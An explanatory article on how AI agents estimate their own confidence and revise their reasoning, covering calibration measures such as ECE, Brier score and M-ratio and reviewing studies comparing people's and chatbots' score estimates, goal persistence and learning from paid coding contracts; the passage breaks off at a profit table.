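# How AI agents monitor their own confidence and revise their reasoning strategies

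## What it means for an agent to monitor and revise its reasoning

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, opening files, calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. A second program, the harness, supplies the model's tools and the text it works from (its context), and controls when the model runs again. Psychologists call the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking metacognition. For agents, the practical questions are how well an agent can estimate whether its reasoning will succeed, and whether it reasons differently after a failure.

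Suppose a company asks an agent to add up a month of travel expenses. The agent opens the export from the accounting system, sums the column of amounts, and returns a total with an estimated 90% chance of being right. The total is wrong because some rows are in dollars and others in euros, and the agent treated them all as euros. When an employee objects, the agent goes back to the file, finds the currency column, and writes a note that this export lists amounts in the currency of payment, so they must be converted before adding. The episode (one attempt at a task, from start to finish) then ends, and the harness clears the context before another department's expenses arrive the next morning.

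The agent's 90% was a poor estimate, but it was an example of metacognitive monitoring, which means estimating the state or likely success of one's own reasoning. Metacognitive control means using such an estimate to change what one does next. Had its estimate been 50%, the agent might have looked through the file again before answering, or asked someone. Revision is a change in how the agent handles expense exports from then on, and the morning's task will show whether it happened. An agent can easily have some of these abilities without the others. It can report low confidence and submit its answer anyway, or recheck everything without estimating its confidence at all. It can also write an excellent note that no harness ever includes in its later context.

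### Two levels

The distinction between monitoring and control comes from research on human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides a thinker's processes into an object-level, which learns and recalls, and a meta-level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction. Control gives the meta-level no information about how the work is going, so a system that steers itself needs monitoring as a separate component.

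Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own thinking as a student of optics treats a telescope, as an imperfect instrument whose distortions need describing. They added that a distorted report still matters because the system acts on it. In an earlier experiment by Nelson and a colleague, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they later recalled 49%. Their rule for stopping was reasonable, but it relied on inaccurate estimates of what they would remember. An agent that stops checking once it reaches 90% confidence runs the same risk.

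Experimenters can look for control separately from monitoring. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three 2025 models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508) simple two-way judgements, such as whether a sentence came from speech or from writing. They varied the prompt so that it named one of the two answers as high-risk, then measured how much evidence a model seemed to need before giving that answer. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other two models did in most comparisons. The experiment used no confidence ratings. It shows that the models' choices responded to risk, but not how good the estimates behind those choices were.

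Revision goes beyond control of the next step, though the 1990 model has room for it. In that model, control changes either the state of the object-level process or the process itself. The learner also has a library of strategies, with an estimate of how quickly each one works on each kind of material. Choosing a strategy from the library is control, while rewriting an entry because the strategy worked poorly would be revision. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, restate the two-level model for language models and similarly distinguish allocating effort within a task from improving how a system learns across tasks.

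*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no settled definition of metacognition in AI research. Some researchers use the word for any revision of a draft answer, some for a model's belief that it knows a claim, true or not, and some for the ability to switch strategy when a task changes. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, add prompting styles, tool use and agent memory to these uses. They propose defining metacognition functionally, as a capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity, a definition that implies nothing about conscious experience. Servajean and Servajean likewise take no position on whether their models genuinely monitor themselves.

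Ji and colleagues write the process as a chain, u → z → a → h. The system produces some intermediate material u (a draft, a reasoning trace, a retrieved document), interprets it as a signal z about how the work is going, maps that signal to an action a, and carries the consequences into its later state h. In the expenses case, u is the total, z is the 90%, a is the decision to submit, and h is whatever the system retains the next morning. They count monitoring as metacognitive only if something downstream can use the signal. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a looser definition, in which monitoring is present wherever an internal signal separates a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, even without a distinct second system. This definition suits measurement because an experimenter can score an estimate that nothing acts on, but a good score gives little indication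 of whether an agent would use the estimate.

### Inferential policies

When an agent revises its reasoning, it changes an inferential policy, which is a standing way of getting from evidence to a conclusion or an action, including when to check and when to stop. Reading the currency column before adding up any export is a policy because it covers cases the agent has not yet met, whereas the fact that March's export contained dollar rows concerns only one file. An agent has policies even if nobody has written them down, and it was following one when it summed the amounts without checking the currency column.

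This idea comes from a philosophical account of human inference. Shea's *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* starts from the observation that reasoning is more than one thought causing another. The philosopher Paul Boghossian described a highly strung man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, finds himself concluding that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought arises because of what the first one means, but it does not seem to him to follow. Some philosophers say that a reasoner must also believe that the conclusion follows. But that belief may become another premise, and the reasoner would then need a further belief about how it supports the conclusion. Others require only flexible behaviour, which does not distinguish the highly strung man from an ordinary reasoner.

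Shea proposes that a feeling of reliability accompanies the step from premises to conclusion. This feeling is a simple signal that roughly tracks how trustworthy that pattern of inference is. When it is strong, the reasoner carries on, and when it is weak, the reasoner holds back, looks for more information or stops to deliberate. It differs from the "feeling of rightness" that psychologists have studied, which attaches to the conclusion rather than the step and also depends on things like how familiar the conclusion is.

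Shea thinks experience adjusts the signal, probably through three influences: contradictions that a pattern of inference leads to, expectations it produces that turn out to be wrong, and other people's reactions. For example, newcomers to philosophy tend to accept that for any property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. After learning that this principle produces contradictions, they still tend to use it, but warily. All this is a hypothesis, which Shea extrapolates from experiments on perception, memory and people's confidence in their conclusions.

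One part of the argument applies directly to agents. Reflecting on a bad inference stops the reasoner from drawing it that time, but most thinking happens without reflection, so the effect is temporary unless it changes how the reasoner is disposed to think later. The expenses agent reflected well, but whether it revised its policy depends on whether the reflection changed those dispositions. The role that Shea describes also doesn't require the agent to feel anything. The signal could be a number in a file, as long as it is attached to a way of reasoning, rises and falls with results, and governs how freely the agent relies on that way of reasoning.

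### Where an agent can keep a revision

*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) names feedback and memory as the two mechanisms agents use to refine their reasoning policies across tasks. The employee's objection supplied the feedback. Memory is more complicated because a revision can be stored in the current context, in saved text, or in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), and the end of an episode affects each differently.

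A lesson in the context takes effect immediately. The agent will convert currencies correctly for the rest of the session because the objection and its own correction are still in the text it processes. When the harness clears the context, the lesson is lost, and the next morning the same model handles the same kind of export with its old policy. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes this as normal for agents that approach each task in isolation and so repeat past errors and discard what they could have learned from related problems.

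Stored text outlasts the episode, though sometimes only briefly. One procedure in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gives a model three trials at each reasoning problem. After a failed trial, a separate model call produces at most five sentences on where the reasoning went wrong, what to verify next time, and one different approach to try. The instructions forbid any hint of the correct answer. The notes accumulate over the trials, but the model uses them to retry the same problem.

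A lesson meant for other tasks needs more structure. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), the model writes each lesson as a record with five parts: a generic title, the guidance and its rationale, the evidence from the episode, a cue for when the lesson applies, and a confidence rating of low, medium or high based on how clearly the episode supports it. For the expenses agent, the cue might be "task planning: file lists amounts in several currencies". The instructions bar the model from claiming that one episode proves a lesson will work in future. Further calls merge the new records into two pools, one for lessons from successes and one for lessons from failures, and the harness inserts the updated pools into the context for the next block of tasks. The confidence rating serves part of the same purpose as Shea's feeling of reliability, but it starts from a single episode and has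 to be useful enough to update later.

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) reviews systems that store other kinds of text. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable routines from past runs, Agentic Context Engineering maintains a playbook and keeps refining it, and Experiential Reflective Learning retrieves heuristics relevant to the current task. None of these systems changes the model itself, so a lesson takes effect only if the harness supplies the right text at the right moment and the model follows it. *ReasoningBank* also depends on the agent's own judgment of whether an episode succeeded, with no outside check. An expenses agent that trusted its own 90% confidence would have stored the faulty procedure as a success.

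Weights are the most durable place to store a lesson and the hardest to edit. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) stores lessons there. After a verified failure, the model receives the task, the reason for the failure, the available tools and a condensed record of the attempt, but not the correct answer or any hidden tests. It then writes examples, each an instruction with a response, that teach the procedure missing from its attempt. These examples train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that attaches to the model. The model can use a lesson stored in weights without retrieving it or being reminded of it. However, nobody can read or delete the lesson like a line in a file, and further training may overwrite it, though a separate adapter can at least be removed.

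### When a revision is stable

A change to an agent's reasoning may be bad even if it lasts until the next day. A revision is stable if it transfers to new tasks, survives later learning, and changes when the evidence contradicts it.

A lesson transfers only if it also helps the agent with files other than the original export. If the agent now converts currencies in travel files but adds pounds to kilograms in a shipping file, it has learned a fix for only one format. A lesson can also be applied too broadly, for example if the agent starts to convert figures in files that never mixed currencies. The cue in a stored lesson is meant to specify when the lesson applies, but a single failure gives little evidence about when that is.

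The currency check survives later learning only if the agent still performs it after learning a hundred more lessons about duplicate receipts and date formats. Storing the lesson as text does not guarantee this. If a model rewrites the whole pool of lessons at every update, as in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, any rewrite can drop or blur an old lesson.

Now suppose that in June the accounting system begins to convert every amount into euros, and keeps the currency column as a record of how the traveller paid. An agent that follows its note will convert the amounts twice, and would do better with no note at all. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports losses of this kind from out-of-date experience. Whatever protects a lesson against later learning also protects it after it has become false. An agent can keep lessons durable and still withdraw false ones only if it keeps comparing its results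 with those it expected from the lesson, which means monitoring a policy instead of a single answer.

### Measuring confidence

Stated confidence is the probability of success that a model reports in words or numbers. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) separate two properties of such reports that researchers often conflate. Bias is the general tendency towards high or low confidence, and it shows up as poor calibration, meaning that stated confidence differs from the actual rate of success. Sensitivity, or discrimination, is how well confidence separates successes from failures.

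Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, stating 90% confidence on six and 60% on the other four. If it succeeds at four of the first group and one of the second, its average confidence is 78% and its success rate is 50%, so it is overconfident by 28 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and success rate across groups of tasks with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 0.90 − 0.67 = 0.23 and 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, so the ECE is 0.28. This equals the agent's overall overconfidence only because it was overconfident in both groups. If it had been overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, the errors would partly cancel in the overall average but not in the ECE.

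The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Each success at 90% adds 0.01 and each failure at 90% adds 0.81; the success at 60% adds 0.16 and each failure at 60% adds 0.36. The total is 2.90, which divided by ten tasks gives a score of 0.29. An agent that answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

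AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means every success had higher confidence than every failure. For example, five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. If the success has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the failure does in 2, and the other 11 are ties, the AUROC is (12 + 5.5) / 25 = 0.70.

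Now subtract 0.28 from every estimate, so that 90% becomes 62% and 60% becomes 32%.

| Measure | As stated | After subtracting 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| ECE | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The correction removes most of the miscalibration but adds no information about which tasks will fail. The Brier score equals a term for miscalibration, minus a term for how far success rates differ between the groups, plus a term for the uncertainty of the outcomes. The correction improves the score by lowering the miscalibration term from 0.082 to 0.003, and leaves the other two terms at 0.042 and 0.250.

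A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli imagines a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right. Its ECE is close to zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers. A second model that reports 95% when right and 60% when wrong has a worse ECE, but its confidence is far more informative. Servajean and Servajean give the reverse case, a respondent who states 100% on every correct answer and 99% on every wrong one, which is perfect discrimination but terrible calibration. Which failing matters more depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to let an agent act on its own needs the probability to be about right, while someone with time to recheck ten results out of a hundred mainly needs the ranking.

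AUROC is also flawed because it tends to rise when the underlying task gets easier. In the extreme case, someone who guesses at a two-way question gets half the answers right by luck and has no way to tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. The M-ratio corrects for this by taking into account how well someone performs the task itself, which is measured by d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A judge who answers "speech" for 84% of spoken sentences and 16% of written ones has a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the judge's confidence ratings, and the M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau read as 70% efficiency, meaning that 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost in the confidence judgement.

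Servajean and Servajean found M-ratios of about 0.65 to 0.90 for their three 2025 models, all below the ideal. The ranking depended on the measure. Mistral's model on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek's on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, but a lower AUROC, in line with its weaker performance on the task itself.

The M-ratio does not suit every task. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on human data and found faults in all of them. Most apply only to two-choice tasks, which agents seldom face. Cacioli at first computed M-ratios for four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on open-ended factual questions, then abandoned the measure. Without a two-way choice, both halves of the ratio come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so the ratio is near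 1 almost regardless of how well the model monitors itself. The replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, I(correct; confidence) / H(correct). For the ten tasks above, it is about 0.12, and subtracting 0.28 leaves it unchanged.

All of these figures also depend on judging success reliably. Cacioli later found that, among answers human judges accepted, the automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's and 26% of another's because it failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences. With better marking, the Mistral model's confidence fell from the most informative of the four to the third most informative, and the finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence largely disappeared. The survey by Liu and colleagues still relies on the earlier version. The same error can affect agents wherever an automatic test or another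 model decides whether they succeeded.

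## How people and models adjust confidence after seeing their results

People can usually estimate their exam mark better after sitting the exam than before it, even if it hasn't been graded. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots' estimates improve in the same way. They gave people and chatbots five tasks between late 2023 and early 2025, and in three of them asked for an estimate of the total score before and after the main round. Participants saw the correct answers only in a short practice round before the first estimate, so any later change in their estimates had to come from doing the task rather than from feedback.

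### Five tasks for people and chatbots

In two tasks, participants predicted future events and estimated their scores only after making all their predictions. Over ten weeks, 502 people predicted the winners of American football games. They got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%. ChatGPT-3.5, which made its predictions once a week, got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%, while Google's Bard got 56.7% right and estimated 65.7%. The day before the 2024 Oscars, 106 people picked 3.65 of nine winners on average and thought they had picked 4.29. Gemini 1.0 Ultra averaged 6.13 correct picks over 15 runs, and its average estimate was also 6.13.

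In the other three tasks, people and chatbots gave estimates both before and after the task. In a drawing game, 164 people had 15 seconds to name each of 20 rough sketches. In a trivia game, 110 people answered 22 questions about whether a number was above or below a given value, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did). In the last task, 110 people answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, for example whether the women's basketball team had higher grades than the men's. The university's data was not public, so nobody could look up the answers. Each chatbot played the drawing game 30 times and each question game 100 times.

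| Task | Participant | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (of 20) | People | 13.10 | 12.87 | 12.38 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 12.50 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 14.40 | 0.93 |
| Trivia (of 22) | People | 11.15 | 9.69 | 11.52 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 17.21 | 13.81 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 16.47 | 9.82 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 16.16 |
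| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 13.16 |
| University (of 30) | People | 17.96 | 16.72 | 15.45 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 22.92 | 16.30 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 20.24 | 16.68 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 19.28 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 14.10 |

After each task, people's average estimates of their scores fell, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini rose, though only very slightly for ChatGPT-4o. On average, Gemini expected to recognize ten of the 20 sketches, recognized fewer than one, and afterwards estimated that it had recognized 14.

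People did not always become more accurate when they lowered their estimates. In the drawing game, their average error (the distance between a person's estimate and their own score) fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. In the university game, it fell from 4.84 questions to 4.28, which was only marginally significant. In the trivia game, people's first estimate was about right on average, but their later estimate fell below 11, the score they could expect from tossing a coin. Perhaps working through hard questions simply makes people more pessimistic, which improves their estimates if they started out overconfident and otherwise makes them worse. The group averages can't show whether the people who did worst also lowered their estimates most.

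Claude Haiku 3.5 lowered its estimate in both games it played and became more accurate each time. Sonnet 3.5 also became more accurate in the trivia game, by raising an estimate that had been too low. Carnegie Mellon University's press release *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* therefore goes too far in reporting that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. The release also quotes Cash's example of people who expect 18 correct answers, get 15, and afterwards estimate about 16. That would close two-thirds of the gap between expectation and score, but on average people actually closed about a third of it for the sketches and half for the university questions.

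Cash and colleagues think people can draw on evidence that chatbots lack, such as how easily an answer came to mind or how uncomfortable they felt while guessing. Psychologists call these mnemonic cues. But ChatGPT-4's confidence ratings for individual sketches distinguished right from wrong guesses about as well as people's ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.79. It still overestimated its total score by 3.6 sketches.

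### How much the comparison can bear

Apart from the change in estimates, the chatbots usually did as well as people or better. Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of average error in the estimated total. The chatbots did better in 13, tied in four and did worse in seven. In 28 comparisons of discrimination, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, the chatbots did better in ten, tied in 14 and did worse in four. Sonnet 3.5 discriminated clearly better than people on trivia questions, with an average AUROC of 0.66 within each run, against 0.55 within each person. On the university questions, people scored higher than Sonnet 3.7, at 0.57 against 0.53, but both were close to chance.

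People and models can also have similar average errors but very different patterns of error. Before the trivia game, ChatGPT-4o's estimates were off by an average of 3.39 questions and people's by 3.51. People's errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out across the group, whereas ChatGPT-4o usually guessed too high. Averaging several people's estimates would therefore have reduced the error a great deal, but averaging several runs of ChatGPT-4o would have reduced it very little.

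As Cash and colleagues acknowledge, a hundred runs of a chatbot on the same 22 questions don't amount to a hundred independent participants. The runs give a good idea of how the chatbot behaves on those questions, but a different set might produce a different ranking. In the drawing game, people and ChatGPT-4 tended to be overconfident about the same words (a correlation of 0.91), but in the trivia game, people's overconfidence on each question did not correlate significantly with any chatbot's. The human sample is also limited, since the participants were paid online volunteers who earned a cent per correct answer, while the chatbots were leading commercial products.

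The age of the models is a bigger problem. Cash and colleagues saw no improvement across the generations they tested, but the newest model was from early 2025. Liu and colleagues describe a follow-up by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, could report how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people could. Calibration has also improved in some model families. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), expected calibration error fell from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and from 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.069 for Opus 4.6. The only human tester scored 0.053, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.344. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) still found models overconfident overall, with 88% stated confidence and 79% accuracy. Their overconfidence grew as questions got harder, as people's does.

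None of this work tests whether a current model revises its estimate after doing a task, and there appears to be no direct replication of the Cash study on models from 2026. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which used 100 programming tasks that each required changes to several files. Before work began, an agent read the code and estimated the chance that another agent running on the same model would succeed. After the work was finished, an agent reviewed the proposed change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

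After the work, one model was more overconfident and two were less so. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of tasks, and its overconfidence rose from 35 percentage points before the work to 39 after it. Claude Opus 4.5's overconfidence fell slightly, from 37 to 34. Gemini 3 Pro expected 99% success beforehand and 77% afterwards, but its actual success rate was 22%. Its overconfidence therefore fell by 22 points, though it was still the highest of the three. Discrimination was a little lower after the work for all three models, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be chance.

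In one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the model might not know the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser. The reviewing agent saw a plausible change and estimated 82%, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that finished work draws attention to how reasonable it looks and away from what made the task hard. That might also explain why the older chatbots grew more confident after producing a list of answers. But the reviewing agent had not done the task itself, and Cash and colleagues think the experience of doing a task is what helps people adjust their confidence.

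Finishing a task is also different from being told the result. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), discussed in the next section, reports that several frontier models become less overconfident when they learn the outcomes.

### How good is the human standard?

The evidence is mixed on whether people have a stable, general ability to judge their own thinking, so it is unclear whether it makes sense to ask if a model has reached the human level. Rahnev found that a person's scores on two halves of the same session agreed closely, but that most measures of metacognition had poor reliability when people were tested again on another day. Flaws in the measures may explain some of this, but a single session still gives a poor estimate of how well a particular person monitors themselves in general.

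Psychologists also disagree about whether the ability carries over from one kind of task to another. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, cite evidence that the brain encodes confidence in the same way for very different decisions, but also studies in which much of the variation between people was specific to perception or to memory. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) examines a similar question for models, namely how the signals behind a trained model's confidence depend on how closely new questions resemble its training data.

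Carpenter and colleagues tested whether training can improve general metacognitive ability. Their participants judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Over eight sessions of 270 trials each, one group earned points when its confidence matched its accuracy, while a control group earned more points for managing harder judgements. The software continually adjusted the brightness to keep everyone's accuracy at about 75%, so that better perception would not be mistaken for better metacognition.

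The 29 people whose training focused on their confidence became better calibrated than the 32 controls. The improvement carried over to images they had not trained on and to a memory test in which they picked out words or shapes they had seen before. Early changes in their confidence level partly accounted for later gains in their metacognitive efficiency (the M-ratio).

The experiment's scoring makes this harder to interpret. It treated ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% chances of being right, and scored each trial as one minus its Brier score. Someone guessing between two images is right half the time, so they can expect a score of 0.50 if they give a rating of 1, which the instructions called "very low confidence", but 0.72 if they give a 2 or 3. A rating of 1 is the best choice only when the person thinks they have less than a one in six chance of being right, which generally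 means they realize they pressed the wrong button. So the training may have partly taught people how to use this unusual scale.

Rouy and colleagues made a similar objection in *Metacognitive improvement* (2022). They noted that the scoring rule did not fit the instructions, and that the first session offered no reward, so people may have put less effort into their ratings then. They ran a new version that corrected both problems and found moderate evidence that training had no effect on how informative people's confidence was. The earlier result is therefore only weak evidence that training can improve a general ability, though feedback may still help people choose a more suitable level of confidence.

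Even when people's confidence becomes more accurate, they may not change their strategy. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, people predicted how well they would remember something and then received feedback on their prediction. The training corrected their underconfidence, but they still set more reminders than they needed. In a later pair of experiments, *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, predictions with feedback improved both calibration and the use of reminders. Making predictions without feedback did not significantly reduce people's bias. Similarly, the chatbots in the Cash study made estimates during the main round but received no feedback on them.

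### When a familiar method gets in the way

People can also keep using a method after a better one becomes available. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. One puzzle is to measure out 100 units using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice. Luchins gave people several puzzles that could be solved by the same method, followed by one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, while those who hadn't usually found the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method fails and the answer is 28 − 3, yet many of the practised group could not solve it.

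This is called the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set, and experts show it too. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), gave strong chess players a position with a well-known five-move checkmate and a less familiar one in three moves. The players found the familiar checkmate and said they were looking for a shorter one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, the players found the shorter one. In a companion study, the effect was weaker in better players, but it still reduced experts' performance to the level of players about three standard deviations less skilled.

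The chess players correctly judged that their solution worked, but they mistakenly believed they were still searching for another. Confidence ratings would not have revealed this mistake. An agent has a comparable problem when it repeats a tool call that used to work after the tool has changed, although the agent's call may no longer work, while the old chess solution still led to checkmate.

### When to give up on a goal

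The closest comparison of persistence in people and models concerns goals rather than methods. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) adapted a fishing game from an earlier study of people. The player fills nets with crab, octopus or fish, and each full net earns a point. In every round, the game offers a quantity of each animal and the player picks one. Picking the animal already in the net adds to the total, while picking a different one empties the net and starts it again with the new animal. The quantities offered change gradually over 300 rounds and sometimes jump.

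Suppose a net that holds 33 already contains 20 crab, but crab offers have fallen to 1 per round and fish offers have jumped to 8. If the offers stay at those levels, filling the net would take 13 more rounds with crab but only 5 if the player starts again with fish, so the player should switch. With 30 crab already in the net, finishing would take only 3 more rounds, so the player should continue with crab. A good player therefore compares how many rounds each option still needs and ignores the effort already spent.

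Molinaro and colleagues searched through possible future moves to calculate how much a player would gain by switching goals at each point. They then found each player's indifference point, the gain at which the player was equally likely to switch or stay. An ideal player has an indifference point of 0. A positive value means the player stays too long, and a negative value means they leave too early. The researchers also measured how often a player who abandoned a worse goal chose the best alternative.

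| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Best choice after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Not given | Too few switches to calculate |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed goals in only ten of its 40 games, and only once in each. The game shuffled the order of the options every round, so the model was not just picking the first one. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, had the opposite problem and abandoned goals too early. It also often gave invalid answers, so its switching may reflect erratic output more than a tendency to give up on goals.

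Qwen3 32B held on to goals about as long as people did but filled fewer nets, partly because it switched to worse alternatives. GPT-5 chose about as well as people when it switched, but it lost points by switching too late. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people on any of the three measures. However, the human data was already public, so Gemini's training data may have included it.

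People also persist for too long in this game, so resembling them is not an achievement. Molinaro and colleagues' more practical result was to separate two faults that would need different remedies. A model like GPT-5 needs to detect earlier that its goal has become bad, while a model like Qwen3 32B also needs to get better at choosing what to do instead.

The main experiment in the same paper gave players more freedom by letting them choose which of six potions to make. They had to discover the recipes by trial and error and weren't paid to learn all six. The 175 people chose the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time, succeeded on 40% of attempts, and scored 64% on a surprise test of all the potions. In a version with acrobatic moves in place of potions, GPT-5 found a goal that worked and repeated its last goal 99% of the time. It succeeded on 95% of attempts but learned little about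 the other moves, and scored only 25% on the test.

GPT-5.4, a newer model, played the original potion game through the same kind of web page that people had used. It also tended to repeat its recipe, but it did so whether or not the recipe had worked, and it succeeded on only 27% of attempts. A lack of feedback cannot explain the repetition, because the game showed the result after every attempt. This test was exploratory and covered only one model.

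In these experiments, unlike people, the ChatGPT and Gemini models of 2024 and early 2025 did not lower their score estimates after a hard task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely gave up a goal in the fishing game. The experiments do not show that people monitor themselves better in general, or that current models cannot learn from their results. To test those claims, researchers would need to tell people and current models their scores, then ask both to predict how they would score on new tasks.

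## Whether models learn their limits from paid coding tasks

Cash and colleagues did not tell their chatbots how they had scored in the main round, so the chatbots could not learn from their results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, published in December 2025, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut offered language models a series of small programming contracts, charged them for failures, and let them see every earlier outcome when deciding on the next contract. Two other experiments in the paper measured confidence without such feedback, one before short tasks and one throughout longer ones. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

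### Confidence before a short task

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that each ask for one Python function. Each task describes what the function should do, names the code libraries it should use, and gives an example. In one conversation, the model saw the task with an instruction not to solve it, and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of succeeding in a single attempt. In another, it wrote the function, and automatic tests checked whether it worked.

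The prompt warned the model that predicting success and then failing would be very costly. Every model was still overconfident. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, with AUROC scores similar to those of the chatbots in the Cash study. Barkan and colleagues had expected newer and larger models to do this much better. The more capable Claude models were better at it than the less capable ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

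The models worked without the long chain of reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. With hidden reasoning, a model could solve the whole task before estimating, so its estimate would not be a prediction. The same restriction applied to the contracts.

### How the contracts work

In the second experiment, the prompt told the model that it was a software contractor whose goal was to maximize profit. Each sequence had nine contracts, and each contract was a BigCodeBench task. The model read the task, stated its chance of success, and then accepted or declined. If it declined, it gained and lost nothing. If it accepted, it wrote the function and earned $1 if the code passed every test or lost $1 if it failed any. A message then gave the result and the total profit so far, and the next contract followed, with all the earlier text still in the prompt.

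To choose the tasks, Barkan and colleagues first found 271 that all their models could solve and 193 that none could. They then listed all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts and filled each sequence with tasks drawn at random from the two groups. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after this work, so for each, the researchers replaced any task on which its result differed from the earlier models'.

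As a result, every model could solve exactly half of the contracts, however good it was at programming. Earlier results did not help predict whether the next contract was solvable, because for any pattern of eight results there are two sequences, one with a solvable ninth contract and one with an unsolvable one. A model could therefore make money only by judging whether it could solve each contract, and the main thing it could learn from earlier contracts was how far to trust its estimates.

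A model that accepts every contract gains a dollar on half of them and loses a dollar on the other half, so on average it earns nothing. If it instead accepts half the contracts and succeeds at 65% of those, it earns 0.65 − 0.35 = $0.30 per contract accepted, or $0.15 per contract offered. With perfect foresight, it would accept only the solvable half and earn $0.50 per contract offered.

| Way of choosing | Contracts accepted | Success rate on those | Profit per contract offered |
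|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 50% | $0.00 |
| Accept half at random | 50% | 50% | $0.00 |
| Accept half, with some skill | 50% | 65% | $0.15 |
| Perfect foresight | 50% | 100% | $0.50 |

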